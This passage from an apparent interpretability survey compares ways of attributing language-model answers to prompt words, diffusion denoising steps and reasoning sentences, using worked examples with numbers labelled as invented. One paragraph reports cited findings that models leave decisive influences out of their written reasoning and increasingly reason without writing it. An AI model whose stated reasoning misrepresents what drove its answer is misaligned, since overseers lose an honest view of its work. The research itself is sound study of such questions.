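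All three experiments use one small model that fills in positions in random order, whereas LLaDA and Steerling usually start with the positions where they are most confident, so the findings may not carry over to those models. Aswal and Hudelot also did not confirm the scores by changing individual facts or swapping activity inside the network. They describe their results, including the finding that wrong answers drew on the right facts, as hypotheses for such tests.

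## Finding the step at which the answer was fixed

Besides asking which prompt words account for "Paris", one can ask when the model settled on "Paris" and not another capital. For a diffusion model, this is the denoising-stage setting, where credit goes to the steps of generation. The step that fixed the answer could mean any of these:

- the step at which "Paris" first becomes the model's top guess, meaning the likeliest token for a position that is still masked
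- the step at which the program commits "Paris"
- the step that lowers the final score of "Paris" most when someone disturbs it

To measure disturbance, Nguyen suggests removing a step or changing its noise schedule, then running the process to the end and recording how much the answer's log-probability falls.

In the invented run below, the model fills in one token per step. The analyst disturbs a step by forbidding the token the model chose, forcing the model to take its second choice, and letting the run continue. The last column shows how much this lowers the log-probability of "Paris" just before the model fills it in.

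| Step | Answer before the step | Top guess for the fourth position | Probability of "Paris" | Token filled in | Fall if disturbed (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | □ □ □ □ □ | Lyon | 0.20 | . | 0.01 |
| 2 | □ □ □ □ . | Paris | 0.45 | the | 0.87 |
| 3 | the □ □ □ . | Paris | 0.48 | city | 3.86 |
| 4 | the city □ □ . | Paris | 0.85 | of | 0.02 |
| 5 | the city of □ . | Paris | 0.95 | Paris | – |

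"Paris" becomes the top guess at step 2, and the program commits it at step 5, but the answer is most sensitive to a change at step 3. If the model can't write "city" there, it writes "seat", and "the seat of □." makes "government" likely. The probability of "Paris" then falls from 0.95 to 0.02. Step 5 has no sensitivity value because forbidding "Paris" there would remove the answer by definition.

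The simpler denoising-stage score used earlier, the rise in log-probability from one state to the next, is highest for step 1. Filling in the full stop raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.20 to 0.45, or 0.81 nats, while filling in "city" adds 0.57 nats. But the later words would have made "Paris" likely even without the full stop, so disturbing step 1 has almost no effect on the final score. The disturbance measure accounts for this recovery, but its result depends on which replacement is used. If the second choice at step 3 had been "town", the score of "Paris" would hardly have changed.

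### Early top guesses in diffusion models

In August 2025, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding*, reported that correct answers often become top guesses long before generation ends. They gave LLaDA-8B the school mathematics problems of GSM8K and recorded its top guesses at every step. Among the replies that ended with the correct answer, they noted when that answer first appeared as the top guess:

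| Method of choosing positions | By a quarter of the steps | By half of the steps |
|---|---|---|
| Low-confidence remasking | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| Low-confidence remasking, with "Answer:" added | 59.7% | 75.8% |
| Random remasking | 88.5% | 97.2% |

The 97% figure that Li and colleagues emphasise comes from random remasking, which chooses the predictions to keep at random rather than by confidence. The low-confidence remasking runs also generated the reply in blocks of 32 tokens, while the random runs used a single block of 256, so block size may explain part of the gap between the two methods. In another of their tests, random remasking was less accurate than low-confidence remasking (63.8% against 71.3%).

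Adding "Answer:" near the end of the reply marks where the number belongs. The large improvement from this label suggests that the model's initial uncertainty is often about where to put the answer as well as what it is.

These percentages don't show how often an early top guess is right, because they leave out replies that ended wrong. They also count the first match with the correct answer, even if the model later changed its guess. Li and colleagues tested early stopping on all the problems with a method called Prophet, which fills in the rest of the reply at once when the top guess in the answer region is far enough ahead of the runner-up. Prophet needed about 160 of 256 steps on average and solved 77.9% of the problems, compared with 77.1% for full runs. With only 64 steps for every problem, accuracy was 58.8%. Many answers are therefore ready early, but the right time to stop varies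 by problem.

### From top guess to committed token

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Two Clocks in Diffusion MLLMs*, studied LaViDa, a diffusion model that answers questions about images. They recorded when the top guess for the answer position stopped changing and when the program committed the token. Each run had 64 steps and 128 positions.

| Question set | Top guess settles (mean step) | Program commits the answer (mean step) | Reasoning still unwritten when the guess settles |
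|---|---|---|---|
| V\*Bench, one block | 6.4 | 23.7 | 89.4% |
| M³CoT, one block | 0.9 | 7.6 | 98.1% |
| ScienceQA, one block | 1.9 | 12.1 | 96.2% |
| V\*Bench, blocks of 8 | 53.8 | 56.0 | 1.7% |

With one block, the answer settled while nearly all the reasoning that precedes it in the text was still blank. With blocks of 8, the answer settled more than 47 steps later for the same model and questions. Much of that delay occurs because the recording contains no guess for the answer position until the program reaches the block containing it. The step at which an answer settles therefore depends on the decoding schedule as well as the model.

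An early settled guess is also poor evidence that the answer is right. On M³CoT and ScienceQA, the guess settled, on average, with more than 95% of the reasoning still unwritten, for both right and wrong answers.

The step at which an answer was fixed is harder to find in models that can revise their text. In *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) recorded which positions DiffusionGemma accepted in each pass. In 380 of 600 replies, the model later withdrew at least one accepted token, so the first acceptance of "Paris" might not be the final one. In mathematics, code and open-ended replies, it accepted about 13 to 26 tokens per pass, so an analyst often can't tell from the record which of two words came first. The model also accepts the padding after the end of a reply early, which distorts the measured order unless the analyst leaves the padding out.

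### When the answer comes before the reasoning

A diffusion model can commit the answer at the end of a reply and fill in the reasoning above it afterwards. In August 2026, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Answer First, Reason Later*, examined how often this happens and whether it harms accuracy. They use "committed" in the sense given earlier. (Aswal and Hudelot define their "commitment step" differently, as the earliest step from which the answer's probability stays above 0.5. In the invented run this is step 4, when "Paris" is still masked.)

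Yeom and colleagues call a reply answer-first if its answer commits before the median token of the reasoning printed ahead of it. They measure this with the order gap:

$$g = t^* - \tilde{\tau}$$

Here $t^*$ is the median commitment time of the answer's tokens and $\tilde{\tau}$ is that of the reasoning tokens, both measured as fractions of the run. A reply is answer-first if the gap is negative. On competition mathematics, LLaDA-8B typically committed the answer after 23% of the steps and the median reasoning token after 50%, a gap of −0.27. About 74% of the replies were answer-first.

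One experiment on 1,069 GSM8K problems compared an instruction that only specified the wording of the last line with one that also included "Let's think step by step." The step-by-step instruction raised the answer-first rate from 15.9% to 24.5%, so asking for reasoning made the model more likely to fix its answer before most of the reasoning was written.

They then restricted the program to committing tokens within 16 positions of the leftmost blank. This raised accuracy from 76.9% to 82.5% with the plain instruction and from 74.3% to 83.2% with the step-by-step one. With the plain instruction, the restriction corrected 59.5% of the answer-first errors but only 16.4% of the others.

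This pattern fits the idea that fixing the answer early causes errors, but other explanations are possible. Replies that give the answer first may come from different kinds of problem, where mistakes are easier to correct. The restriction also changes when every token is fixed, so the benefit may not come from delaying the answer.

### Delaying only the answer

To test the answer position itself, Yeom and colleagues turned 640 GSM8K problems into questions with four options. Every reply had 280 blank positions for reasoning and one for the letter of the answer. In one condition, the program could not fill in the answer before step 140, about halfway through the run. In the comparison condition, it held back a single reasoning token until the same step, one that it would otherwise have filled in at nearly the same time as the answer.

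| Model | No delay | Reasoning token delayed | Answer delayed | Gain over the matched delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 86.7% | 87.5% | 90.0% | 2.5 points |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 87.5% | 88.4% | 90.6% | 2.2 points |
| Dream-7B | 55.3% | 55.8% | 69.7% | 13.9 points |

The controlled test supports a causal claim that the GSM8K comparison can't, because all three conditions used the same problems, so differences between problems can't explain the gain. Holding back a reasoning token for the same period raised accuracy by less than one point, so the gain doesn't come from delaying just any early token.

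The result applies to a layout with a reserved answer position, which encourages early answers. Dream committed the answer after 0.7% of the steps in this layout, but after 42% when it wrote freely on competition mathematics. The answer may also matter because it influences the surrounding text more than an ordinary reasoning token does. Yeom and colleagues matched the two tokens for timing but did not control for this difference. Dream's large gain is hard to compare with the others because its accuracy started much lower.

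The length available for the reply also seems to matter. On competition mathematics with 256 positions, LLaDA-8B committed 80% of its reasoning after the answer, and restricting the order in which it committed positions raised accuracy by 9.3 points. With 1,024 positions, it committed only 2% of its reasoning after the answer, and the restriction raised accuracy by only 0.4 points. When space is short, the model can fix its answer early and then write most of the reply around a conclusion it can no longer change.

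### Resampling a written sentence

An autoregressive model fixes each token as soon as it writes it, so the step at which it commits to an answer is always known. It is harder to tell which earlier sentence made that answer likely. An analyst can stop the model after each sentence and force an immediate answer, which corresponds roughly to reading a diffusion model's top guess. The analyst can also let the model continue freely from that point many times and count the final answers.

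These methods can point to different sentences. Suppose the model reasons about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and that it says "Houston" whenever it doesn't say "Austin". With invented numbers:

| Reasoning so far ends with | "Austin" when forced to answer | "Austin" after free continuation |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing written) | 30% | 70% |
| First I need the state that Dallas is in. | 30% | 98% |
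| Dallas is in Texas. | 95% | 99% |
| The capital of Texas is Austin. | 99% | 99% |

If the model is forced to answer right after each sentence of its reasoning, "Dallas is in Texas" appears to be the step that fixes the answer. If the model is instead allowed to keep reasoning from each sentence, the answer appears to be fixed one sentence earlier, where the model states its plan, because from there it almost always finds Texas and reaches the right answer.

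Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, used free continuation to score sentences. For each sentence $S$, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it, so that the model wrote something else or the same thing again. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of final answers, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ:

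$$\text{importance}(S) = \sum_a q(a) \log \frac{q(a)}{p(a)}$$

Here $p(a)$ is the share of answer $a$ when the sentence is kept, and $q(a)$ is its share when the model writes a replacement. The planning sentence in the example scores $0.70 \log(0.70/0.98) + 0.30 \log(0.30/0.02) = 0.58$ nats, while "Dallas is in Texas" scores 0.004.

The second score is so low partly because most replacements would probably state the same fact in other words. Bogdan and colleagues therefore count only replacements with a sufficiently different meaning, which they judge by comparing embeddings. With this filter, "Dallas is in Texas" could score higher if the remaining replacements led the model to a different answer.

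The researchers applied the method to 20 reasoning texts from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, one correct and one incorrect for each of ten difficult math problems. Sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt, including those that returned to an earlier step, had more influence than sentences that recalled facts or calculated. When the researchers instead forced the model to answer immediately, calculations had the most influence.

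In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first worked toward the wrong answer, 20. In sentence 13, it decided to convert the number to decimal, and the share of continuations that reached the correct answer, 19, rose sharply. Forced answering did not reveal this turning point because the model had not yet done the conversion.

The method requires a lot of computation. The texts averaged 144 sentences, so resampling every sentence would take about 14,400 continuations per text, even if each set of continuations serves as the comparison for the next sentence. Bogdan and colleagues reduced this number by leaving out the sentences after the answer had settled. Twenty texts from one model are also too few to show that planning matters most in general.

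### Equations for the written steps

Resampling measures a sentence's total effect. AttriCoT, the method by Wei and colleagues described earlier, keeps the later text in place and measures direct links. It uses one structural equation, a formula for how an outcome depends on its causes, for each sentence $t$ of the reply:

$$L_t = \sum_s \alpha_{s,t}\, x_s + \sum_{\tau < t} \beta_{\tau,t}\, y_\tau + \gamma_t + u_t$$

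$L_t$ is the sentence's average log-probability per token. $x_s$ is 1 if sentence $s$ of the prompt is present and 0 if the analyst has removed it, and $y_\tau$ is defined the same way for earlier sentences of the reply. The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the importance scores, $\gamma_t$ is a constant, and $u_t$ is the part of $L_t$ that the other terms don't explain. If removing "Dallas is in Texas" lowers $L_t$ for the answer from −0.1 to −2.1, the coefficient for that sentence is 2.0.

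In the default version, the equations add little to leave-one-out. Removing one sentence at a time gives just enough measurements to determine the coefficients, so each coefficient equals the measured fall unless the analyst adds a penalty for large values. The linear model matters more in a second version that also removes pairs of sentences, but that version takes twice as many runs and improved the results by about 1% at most.

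Wei and colleagues compared AttriCoT with another method from *Thought Anchors*, which blocks attention to one sentence and records how the predictions for later sentences change. They removed up to 20% of the preceding sentences, starting with those each method ranked highest, and measured the fall in log-probability. On GSM8K, AttriCoT did 3% to 19% better than the stronger version of the attention method, depending on the model. This lead is smaller than the 15% to 30% mentioned earlier. On logic puzzles with Qwen3-8B, the attention method did slightly better.

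AttriCoT can identify the written sentence that most directly supports "Austin", but not the point at which the model would have reached "Austin" anyway.

### When further reasoning stops changing the answer

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the point after which more reasoning no longer matters. They cut a reasoning text after each sentence, added a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and recorded the model's answer and its confidence. With $p_i$ for the confidence after sentence $i$, the commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise:

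$$i^* = \arg\max_i \,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

If we treat the percentages for "Austin" in the Dallas example as a measure of confidence, the answer was fixed at the step "Dallas is in Texas", where the percentage rises from 30% to 95%.

In 3,119 texts that gpt-oss-20b wrote for competition mathematics, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so the answer tended to settle abruptly. Across four sets of mathematics, logic and science problems, the boundary came after 43% to 68% of the reasoning tokens for gpt-oss-20b, but only 13% to 23% for a Gemma 4 model. The researchers left out problems that the model solved without reasoning, so these figures cover only texts in which reasoning clearly helped.

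They also tested the boundary by adding small errors to numbers in the reasoning of gpt-oss-20b. In one condition, they kept only the text up to the boundary and changed numbers in that text. In the other, they kept the whole text and changed numbers only after the boundary.

| Share of numbers changed | Original answer kept, changes before the boundary | Original answer kept, changes after it |
|---|---|---|
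| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

Errors before the boundary did much more damage than errors after it. However, the comparison makes the later errors look less harmful, because the reasoning before the boundary was still intact. In its original form, the text after the boundary rarely changes the answer, but errors in it can. When half of the later numbers were wrong, the answer changed in 28% of cases.

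Finding the boundary this way requires the complete text, because a larger rise could always come later. Scalena and colleagues trained a small classifier to recognise from the model's internal activity when the answer had settled. On competition mathematics, stopping when the classifier signalled this cut reasoning tokens by 39% and kept 89% of the full accuracy. A more cautious setting cut tokens by 26% and kept 98% of the accuracy.

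A phrase that asks for an answer partway through the reasoning can produce one before the model's answer is fixed. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (Mo, Zhao and Geng, 2026) repeatedly forced answers from two reasoning models as they worked on mathematics problems. When several forced answers in a row first agreed, they were correct 27.5% of the time, compared with 85.2% for the answers given after the completed reasoning. Two ways of asking for the answer gave different results 54% of the time in the first tenth of the reasoning and 16% of the time in the final third. In one case, the model gave the wrong answer, 37, ten times in a row before reaching the correct answer, 46.

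The commitment boundary depends on a jump in confidence rather than on repeated agreement, so this doesn't refute it. Mo and colleagues also tested stopping when the model is confident at a natural break in its reasoning, which saved 28% of the tokens and lost as little as 0.3 percentage points of accuracy. But their results show that a forced answer can stay the same for a long time while the reasoning is still moving towards a different one.

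### No score for "France"

The timing and resampling methods never change the prompt, so they can't measure how much each word in it contributed to the answer. In the invented denoising run, the analyst learns that writing "city" mattered most for "Paris", but not whether "France" or "capital" led the model to write "city". Resampling can show that a plan made "Austin" likely, but not how much "Dallas" contributed to the plan.

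AttriCoT comes closer because it also removes sentences from the prompt. Its coefficients $\alpha$ are prompt scores, but they apply to whole sentences and omit the indirect effects that tracing or regeneration would capture.

Kim and Choi measured the influence of the image in the prompt at each step by comparing the model's predictions with and without it, keeping the partly written reply the same. In a second model, Nemotron, the image had its greatest influence at steps 26 to 31 on average, well after the top guess for the answer had settled at steps 11 to 15. They scored the image as a single feature and did not score any words of the question.

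## What prompt scores cannot say about intermediate states

Prompt scores have the opposite limitation to the timing methods. A score for "France" combines the effects of everything that happened between the prompt and the finished answer, so quite different processes can produce the same score.

### The same score from two different runs

Suppose a masked diffusion model is answering "Paris, a French city" and has two slots left to fill: "□, a □ city". With invented numbers:

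| Words filled in | Probability, full prompt | Probability, without "France" |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris", with the other slot blank | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| "French", with the other slot blank | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.72 | 0.01 |

With the full prompt, the two words are independent, so their joint probability is 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72. Without "France", each word makes the other more likely. The probability of "French" rises from 0.05 to 0.01/0.02 = 0.50 once "Paris" is visible, and the probability of "Paris" rises from 0.02 to 0.01/0.05 = 0.20 once "French" is visible.

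Removing "France" lowers the joint probability from 0.72 to 0.01, so "France" scores $\log 72 = 4.28$ nats whichever slot the model fills first. The order only changes how the steps share this total:

| Filled in first | First step | Second step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | log(0.80/0.02) = 3.69 | log(0.90/0.50) = 0.59 | 4.28 |
| "French" | log(0.90/0.05) = 2.89 | log(0.80/0.20) = 1.39 | 4.28 |

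"France" has most of its effect when the model names the city in the first run, but before the model has named any city in the second. The score of 4.28 is correct for both runs, so it doesn't distinguish them.

The split changes because the two effects overlap. With the other slot blank, "France" adds 3.69 nats to "Paris" and 2.89 to "French". These sum to 6.58, which is 2.30 more than the total. Either word could supply those 2.30 nats of support for the other, and the step that comes first gets credit for all of them.

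Real models may not be this consistent. If "France" is missing and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.30 instead of 0.20 after "French", the run that starts with "French" would score 3.87. If the model filled both slots in one step, it would predict each word without the other, and "France" would score the full 6.58. The prompt score can therefore depend on the steps the model takes, but an analyst still can't infer those steps from the score, because many combinations of steps add up to the same total, whether 3.87 or 4.28.

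### The same run with two different explanations

The reverse inference fails too. Suppose two models both fill in "Paris" at step 1 with a probability of 0.80:

| Prompt | "Paris" at step 1, model A | "Paris" at step 1, model B |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Without "France" | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Without "capital" | 0.60 | 0.02 |

In model A, "France" scores 3.69 nats and "capital" scores 0.29. In model B the scores are swapped, perhaps because the model learned that sentences about capitals often end in "Paris".

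Suppose also that the two models make identical predictions whenever the prompt is intact. They then pass through the same intermediate states and reach "Paris" at the same step, and disturbing a step has the same effect in both. An analyst who knows that step 1 settled the answer still can't tell whether "France" or "capital" was responsible, because the models differ only on altered prompts, which the timing methods never use.

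For this reason, Nguyen says the diffusion settings are not interchangeable. For example, a safety researcher who learns that a harmful reply became fixed at step 5 knows when to interrupt the model, but not which sentence of the prompt to remove.

### Scoring every word at every step

An obvious reply is to do both at once and score each prompt word at each step, much as layer-by-step attribution does for diffusion models. For the run that fills in "Paris" first, and with "capital" affecting only the choice of city, the result might be:

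| Prompt word | Step 1, "Paris" | Step 2, "French" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "France" | 3.69 | 0.59 | 4.28 |
| "capital" | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 |

The table would differ between model A and model B, and between a run that starts with "Paris" and one that starts with "French", so it resolves the objections above. For many purposes, it is the best description available.

The 0.59 in the second column is what "France" adds to "French" when "Paris" is already visible. It leaves out the indirect effect of "France", which is largely why "Paris" appeared. Without either word, the probability of "French" would be 0.05 instead of 0.90. Measuring the indirect effect requires tracing the credit for "Paris" back to the prompt, which relies on further assumptions.

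The table also keeps the original words and filling order fixed, so it doesn't show the states the model would have passed through without "France", which might have led to "Rome, an Italian city".

The columns correspond only to states that the program recorded. Each step is a full pass through dozens of layers, and during that pass the network can compute and use an intermediate result that never appears in the record.

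### Texas, a step the model never writes

The prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" does not mention Texas, yet Claude 3.5 Haiku completes it with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues tested whether the model works out the state or has memorised the answer.

Researchers built a replacement for parts of the network from 30 million features that often correspond to recognisable concepts. They then traced which features activated which others on a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for "Dallas" activated features for "Texas", which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The model completed both steps in a single pass, before writing anything.

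The replacement reproduces the original network imperfectly, so the researchers treated this map as a hypothesis and tested it on Claude itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected those for naming a capital. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the features for naming a capital but hardly affected the "Texas" features. These results and the swap described earlier, in which "California" features led to "Sacramento", are strong evidence that the model uses the intermediate step.

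However, the same map also contained a shortcut to "Austin" that skips "Texas", and the model used both routes. If removing "Dallas" from the prompt lowered the log-probability of "Austin" by 5 nats, the score would be 5 whether the effect ran through "Texas", the shortcut or both.

More careful scoring of the prompt would not reveal the intermediate states, because leave-one-out, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients depend only on the function a network computes. If two networks computed the same function, all three methods would give them identical scores, even if one reached "Austin" by way of Texas and the other had memorised it. Because these scores don't depend on the internal route, they are also more stable than those of AttnLRP.

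### How general the hidden steps are

Anthropic tested hidden steps on more prompts in July 2026. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* assigns each vocabulary word a direction in the network's activity, the one that on average makes the model more likely to say that word now or later. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the direction for "spider" was active in the middle layers. Replacing it with the direction for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

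On 50 two-step prompts, such swaps produced the expected new answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model used the concept before it had the answer. This is evidence against the possibility that the "spider" direction worked only because it already contained some of the answer "8".

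The researchers also gave the model the prompt "the capital of France is" and swapped "France" for "China" inside the network. The model then named China's capital, and the same swap changed its answers about the country's language and continent. The method was less reliable across a wider set of 16 relations involving countries, months, animals and numbers, where 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, and 101 succeeded at double strength.

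The swap shows that the "France" direction can redirect the answer, but not that the model normally needs this direction to answer "Paris". The same paper lists one-step factual recall among the tasks that models can perform without these directions.

Hidden steps do not always appear in their logical order, though in two-step questions they usually do. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) found strong evidence of the intermediate entity by layer 5 of the model it studied, and the probability of the final answer began to rise only after that.

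Longer questions look different. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, studied questions with up to four steps. They copied a vector from inside the network into a different prompt and checked which entity the model then described. The table shows the average earliest layer at which each entity became readable in Llama 3 8B, for questions that the model answered correctly:

| Question | First intermediate entity, at the subject | Final answer, at the last token |
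|---|---|---|
| Two steps | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| Four steps | 5.6 | 4.2 |

In four-step questions, the answer became readable before the first intermediate entity did. Liu and colleagues suggest that early layers recall many loosely related facts at once, and that attention in later layers selects among them. If so, a sequence like "Dallas, then Texas, then Austin" is a reasonable description of how a model answers a two-step question, but a poor one for longer questions.

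An entity can be readable from a model's intermediate states without the model using it. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, a position paper, recommends treating such readings as evidence about timing unless an intervention confirms them. Even an intervention may not locate the step in a single place. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of them represent related concepts.

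### Where the model looks up a fact

"The capital of France is" needs only one fact, but the network still has to find it. Researchers locate the lookup with causal tracing, which uses three runs. The first uses the intact prompt. The second damages the subject, "France", so that the model loses the answer. The third repeats the damaged run but restores one internal state from the intact run. The effect of that state is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

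$$\text{effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{damaged}}}{p_{\text{intact}} - p_{\text{damaged}}}$$

If "Paris" has a probability of 0.80 in the intact run, 0.02 in the damaged run and 0.60 after the restoration, the effect is (0.60 − 0.02)/(0.80 − 0.02), or about 0.74.

Earlier studies found that autoregressive models recall facts in two stages. At the subject's position, the network first gathers facts about the subject, largely regardless of the relation in the prompt. For "France", these might include its capital, language and currency. Later, at the last position of the prompt, the network selects the fact that fits the relation.

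In October 2026, Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, reported a different sequence in LLaDA-8B. They damaged the prompt by masking the subject, and restored different parts of the network at the subject's position:

| Part restored | Effect |
|---|---|
| Attention in the first layer | 0.24 |
| Small networks in the next eight layers | 0.78 |
| Both | 0.94 |

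They then restricted which tokens the subject could attend to in the first layer. That layer kept 84% of its effect when the subject could attend only to the words of the relation, 21% when it could attend only to other subject tokens, and none when it could attend only to the masked positions.

The first layer merges the wording of the relation into the subject's position, and the next eight layers use the merged vector to look up the fact. The result stays at the subject's position until around layers 25 to 28 of 32, when it moves to the masked answer position.

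The 84% figure is imprecise. It is the ratio of an effect of 0.199 to one of 0.238, and the standard error of the first is 0.044, or about 18 percentage points of the total. The ranking of the connections is clearer than the exact size of this share.

### Comparing the tracing studies

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, June 2026) helps show what is specific to diffusion. It compared two diffusion models with autoregressive ones, pairing LLaDA-8B with LLaMA-3-8B and Dream-7B with Qwen2.5-7B. In all four models, the main early site was the small networks in the early to middle layers at the subject's last token. The effect was weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models, even for facts that both models in a pair predicted with similar confidence.

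This agrees with Guo and colleagues on where the lookup happens. Their new claim is about what the vector there contains. They also found a similar sequence in Dream, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems, because Dream's developers started from Qwen's weights. Park and Jo found an additional early attention effect in both Dream and Qwen, so Dream may have inherited it from Qwen, an autoregressive model, rather than acquired it through diffusion training.

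Yao, Song and colleagues (2026) got a different result for LLaDA-8B in *TimeROME-DLM*. They also traced the denoising steps and found the strongest effect in layers 8 to 19, at the second and third of eight steps. This effect was in the vector that each layer passes to the next, not mainly in the small networks.

The method probably explains part of the disagreement. Yao and colleagues restored one layer at a time, and Guo and colleagues found that no single small network contributed more than about 0.03, although the networks together recovered most of the answer. The *TimeROME-DLM* result is also an average over only eight facts, so the exact layers and steps are uncertain.

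### "France" and "capital" as separate causes

If LLaDA processes the France prompt as it processed the prompts in the October experiments, the vector that retrieves "Paris" represents "the capital of France" from the first layer onwards, and the network does not compute the contribution of "France" first and then add that of "capital".

Prompt scores are valid measures of how the output changes when a word is missing, but the scores of two words don't measure separate influences inside the model, because much of the effect can come from the interaction between the words. Attention also mixes information across positions, so only scores computed at the input, before this mixing, refer to the words themselves.

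Causal tracing does not measure how much the words of the relation contribute to the answer, because the damaged run hides only the subject and those words are present in all three runs. The 84% is a share of one layer's effect on restoring the answer, and does not mean that "capital" accounts for 84% of the answer "Paris".

The contrast between the two types of model also depends on word order. An autoregressive model reads left to right, so in "France has its capital in", its state at "France" can't contain anything about "capital". In "The capital of France is", the word "capital" comes first, so an autoregressive model could merge the two words at "France" as well. The tracing results don't show whether it does.

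In the Dallas experiment, the pathways were easier to separate. Suppressing "capital" left "Texas" largely intact, and the model combined the two only when it produced "Austin". That experiment used a different model, method and kind of question. Whether two prompt words act separately therefore has to be tested in each case and can't be determined from their prompt scores.

### Written reasoning as stored state

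When a model writes its reasoning before it answers, some intermediate steps become visible. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) argues that the function of these tokens is to store the state of a calculation so that the model can continue it, not to provide the explanation that prompt scores lack.

Their analogy is a person who has to solve a problem on a whiteboard but loses all memory every ten seconds. In each interval, the person can read the board and add one word. The board has to contain what the person needs to continue in the next interval, but it doesn't have to show how the person arrived at each word, and the person could use abbreviations nobody else understands.

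In an autoregressive model, only the tokens carry information from one step to the next. The model caches some internal results to save time, but it could recalculate all of them from the tokens.

Levy and colleagues illustrate the difference between state and explanation with the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program can calculate each number from the ones before it:

$$42 = 1 \times 14 + 1 \times 5 + 2 \times 2 + 5 \times 1 + 14 \times 1$$

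The program needs the earlier numbers to compute 42, so an attribution method that credits them is correct. But the list 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 doesn't reveal the formula, and different programs could produce it. A program could also add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 whenever it reads one. It would then write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, and anyone who took those numbers literally would misunderstand them.

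If a reply begins "Dallas is in Texas", a high score for "Texas" shows that the model used the token when it predicted "Austin". It doesn't show how the model got from Dallas to Texas, or whether it had already worked out "Austin" before it wrote the sentence.

The argument shows that written reasoning can be useful without being a readable explanation, but not that models actually use private codes. Levy and colleagues go further, stating that the text is not a faithful explanation. They cite experiments in which models left decisive influences out of their written reasoning or answered correctly after irrelevant reasoning. Such cases make the text unreliable, but some of it may still be accurate. For example, if replacing "Texas" with "California" in the text moves the answer towards "Sacramento", the model is using the state's name in its ordinary sense.

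A masked diffusion model's partly filled answer stores state in much the same way. The program passes only the committed tokens to the next step and discards the other predictions. In the earlier five-step run, "Paris" was the top guess from step 2 but stayed masked until step 5. The network had to recompute this guess at each step in between, and the recorded states contain no trace of it.

*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) makes the stronger claim that reasoning happens mainly in internal states and only partly appears in the text. Recent models seem to be doing more of their reasoning internally. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. As that ability grows, more of the steps between a prompt and its answer will go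 unwritten, as "Texas" did.

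## Testing whether an attribution is right

Prompt scores leave out the steps between the prompt and the answer, but an analyst can test them by changing the prompt. If "France" scores far higher than "capital", changing "France" should affect the quantity being explained far more than changing "capital" does. Researchers call scores faithful when they match how the model responds to such changes.

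### The rule for a fair test

Nguyen derives one rule from the attribution contract: change only the eligible features, keep the fixed parts fixed, and re-score the same quantity.

Suppose a gradient method has explained "Paris" in the answer "the city of Paris." The score is the log-probability of "Paris", the words "the city of" stay fixed, and only the prompt can receive credit. The method ranks "France" far above "capital". The table shows two ways to test this ranking, with invented results:

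| Change to the prompt | Log-probability of "Paris" after "the city of" | New answer, if the model writes one |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.05 | the city of Paris. |
| Remove "France" | −3.91 | the city of London. |
| Remove "capital" | −0.11 | a country in Europe. |

The middle column follows the rule. Removing "France" costs 3.86 nats and removing "capital" costs 0.06, so the ranking passes.

The last column breaks the rule because the model writes a new answer each time. "Paris" disappears in both cases, so an analyst would conclude that "capital" mattered as much as "France" and reject a correct ranking. The word "capital" did matter, since it led the model to write about a city. But the attribution was for "Paris" after "the city of" had already been written, when "capital" added little. Generating a new answer measures the word's total effect, which is different from what this attribution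 measures.

The same rule applies in other settings. To test scores for a whole answer, the analyst re-scores all its original tokens. For a diffusion model, this means replaying the whole run with the altered prompt. If the scores are for denoising steps, deleting prompt words doesn't test them, so the analyst has to disturb the steps.

Leave-one-out scores automatically pass the test in the table because the test repeats the calculation that produced them. Removing several words together, or using a different substitute for the removed word, gives a more independent check.

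### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test removes words one at a time, starting with the highest attribution score, and records the model's score after each removal. An insertion test starts from an empty prompt and adds the words back in the same order. If the ranking is good, the model's score falls early in the deletion test and rises early in the insertion test.

Suppose the answer is the single word "Paris". A good method ranks the prompt tokens "France", "capital", "of", "is", "The", and a poor one ranks them in the reverse order. The table gives invented probabilities of "Paris":

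| Tokens removed or added | Deletion, good ranking | Deletion, poor ranking | Insertion, good ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
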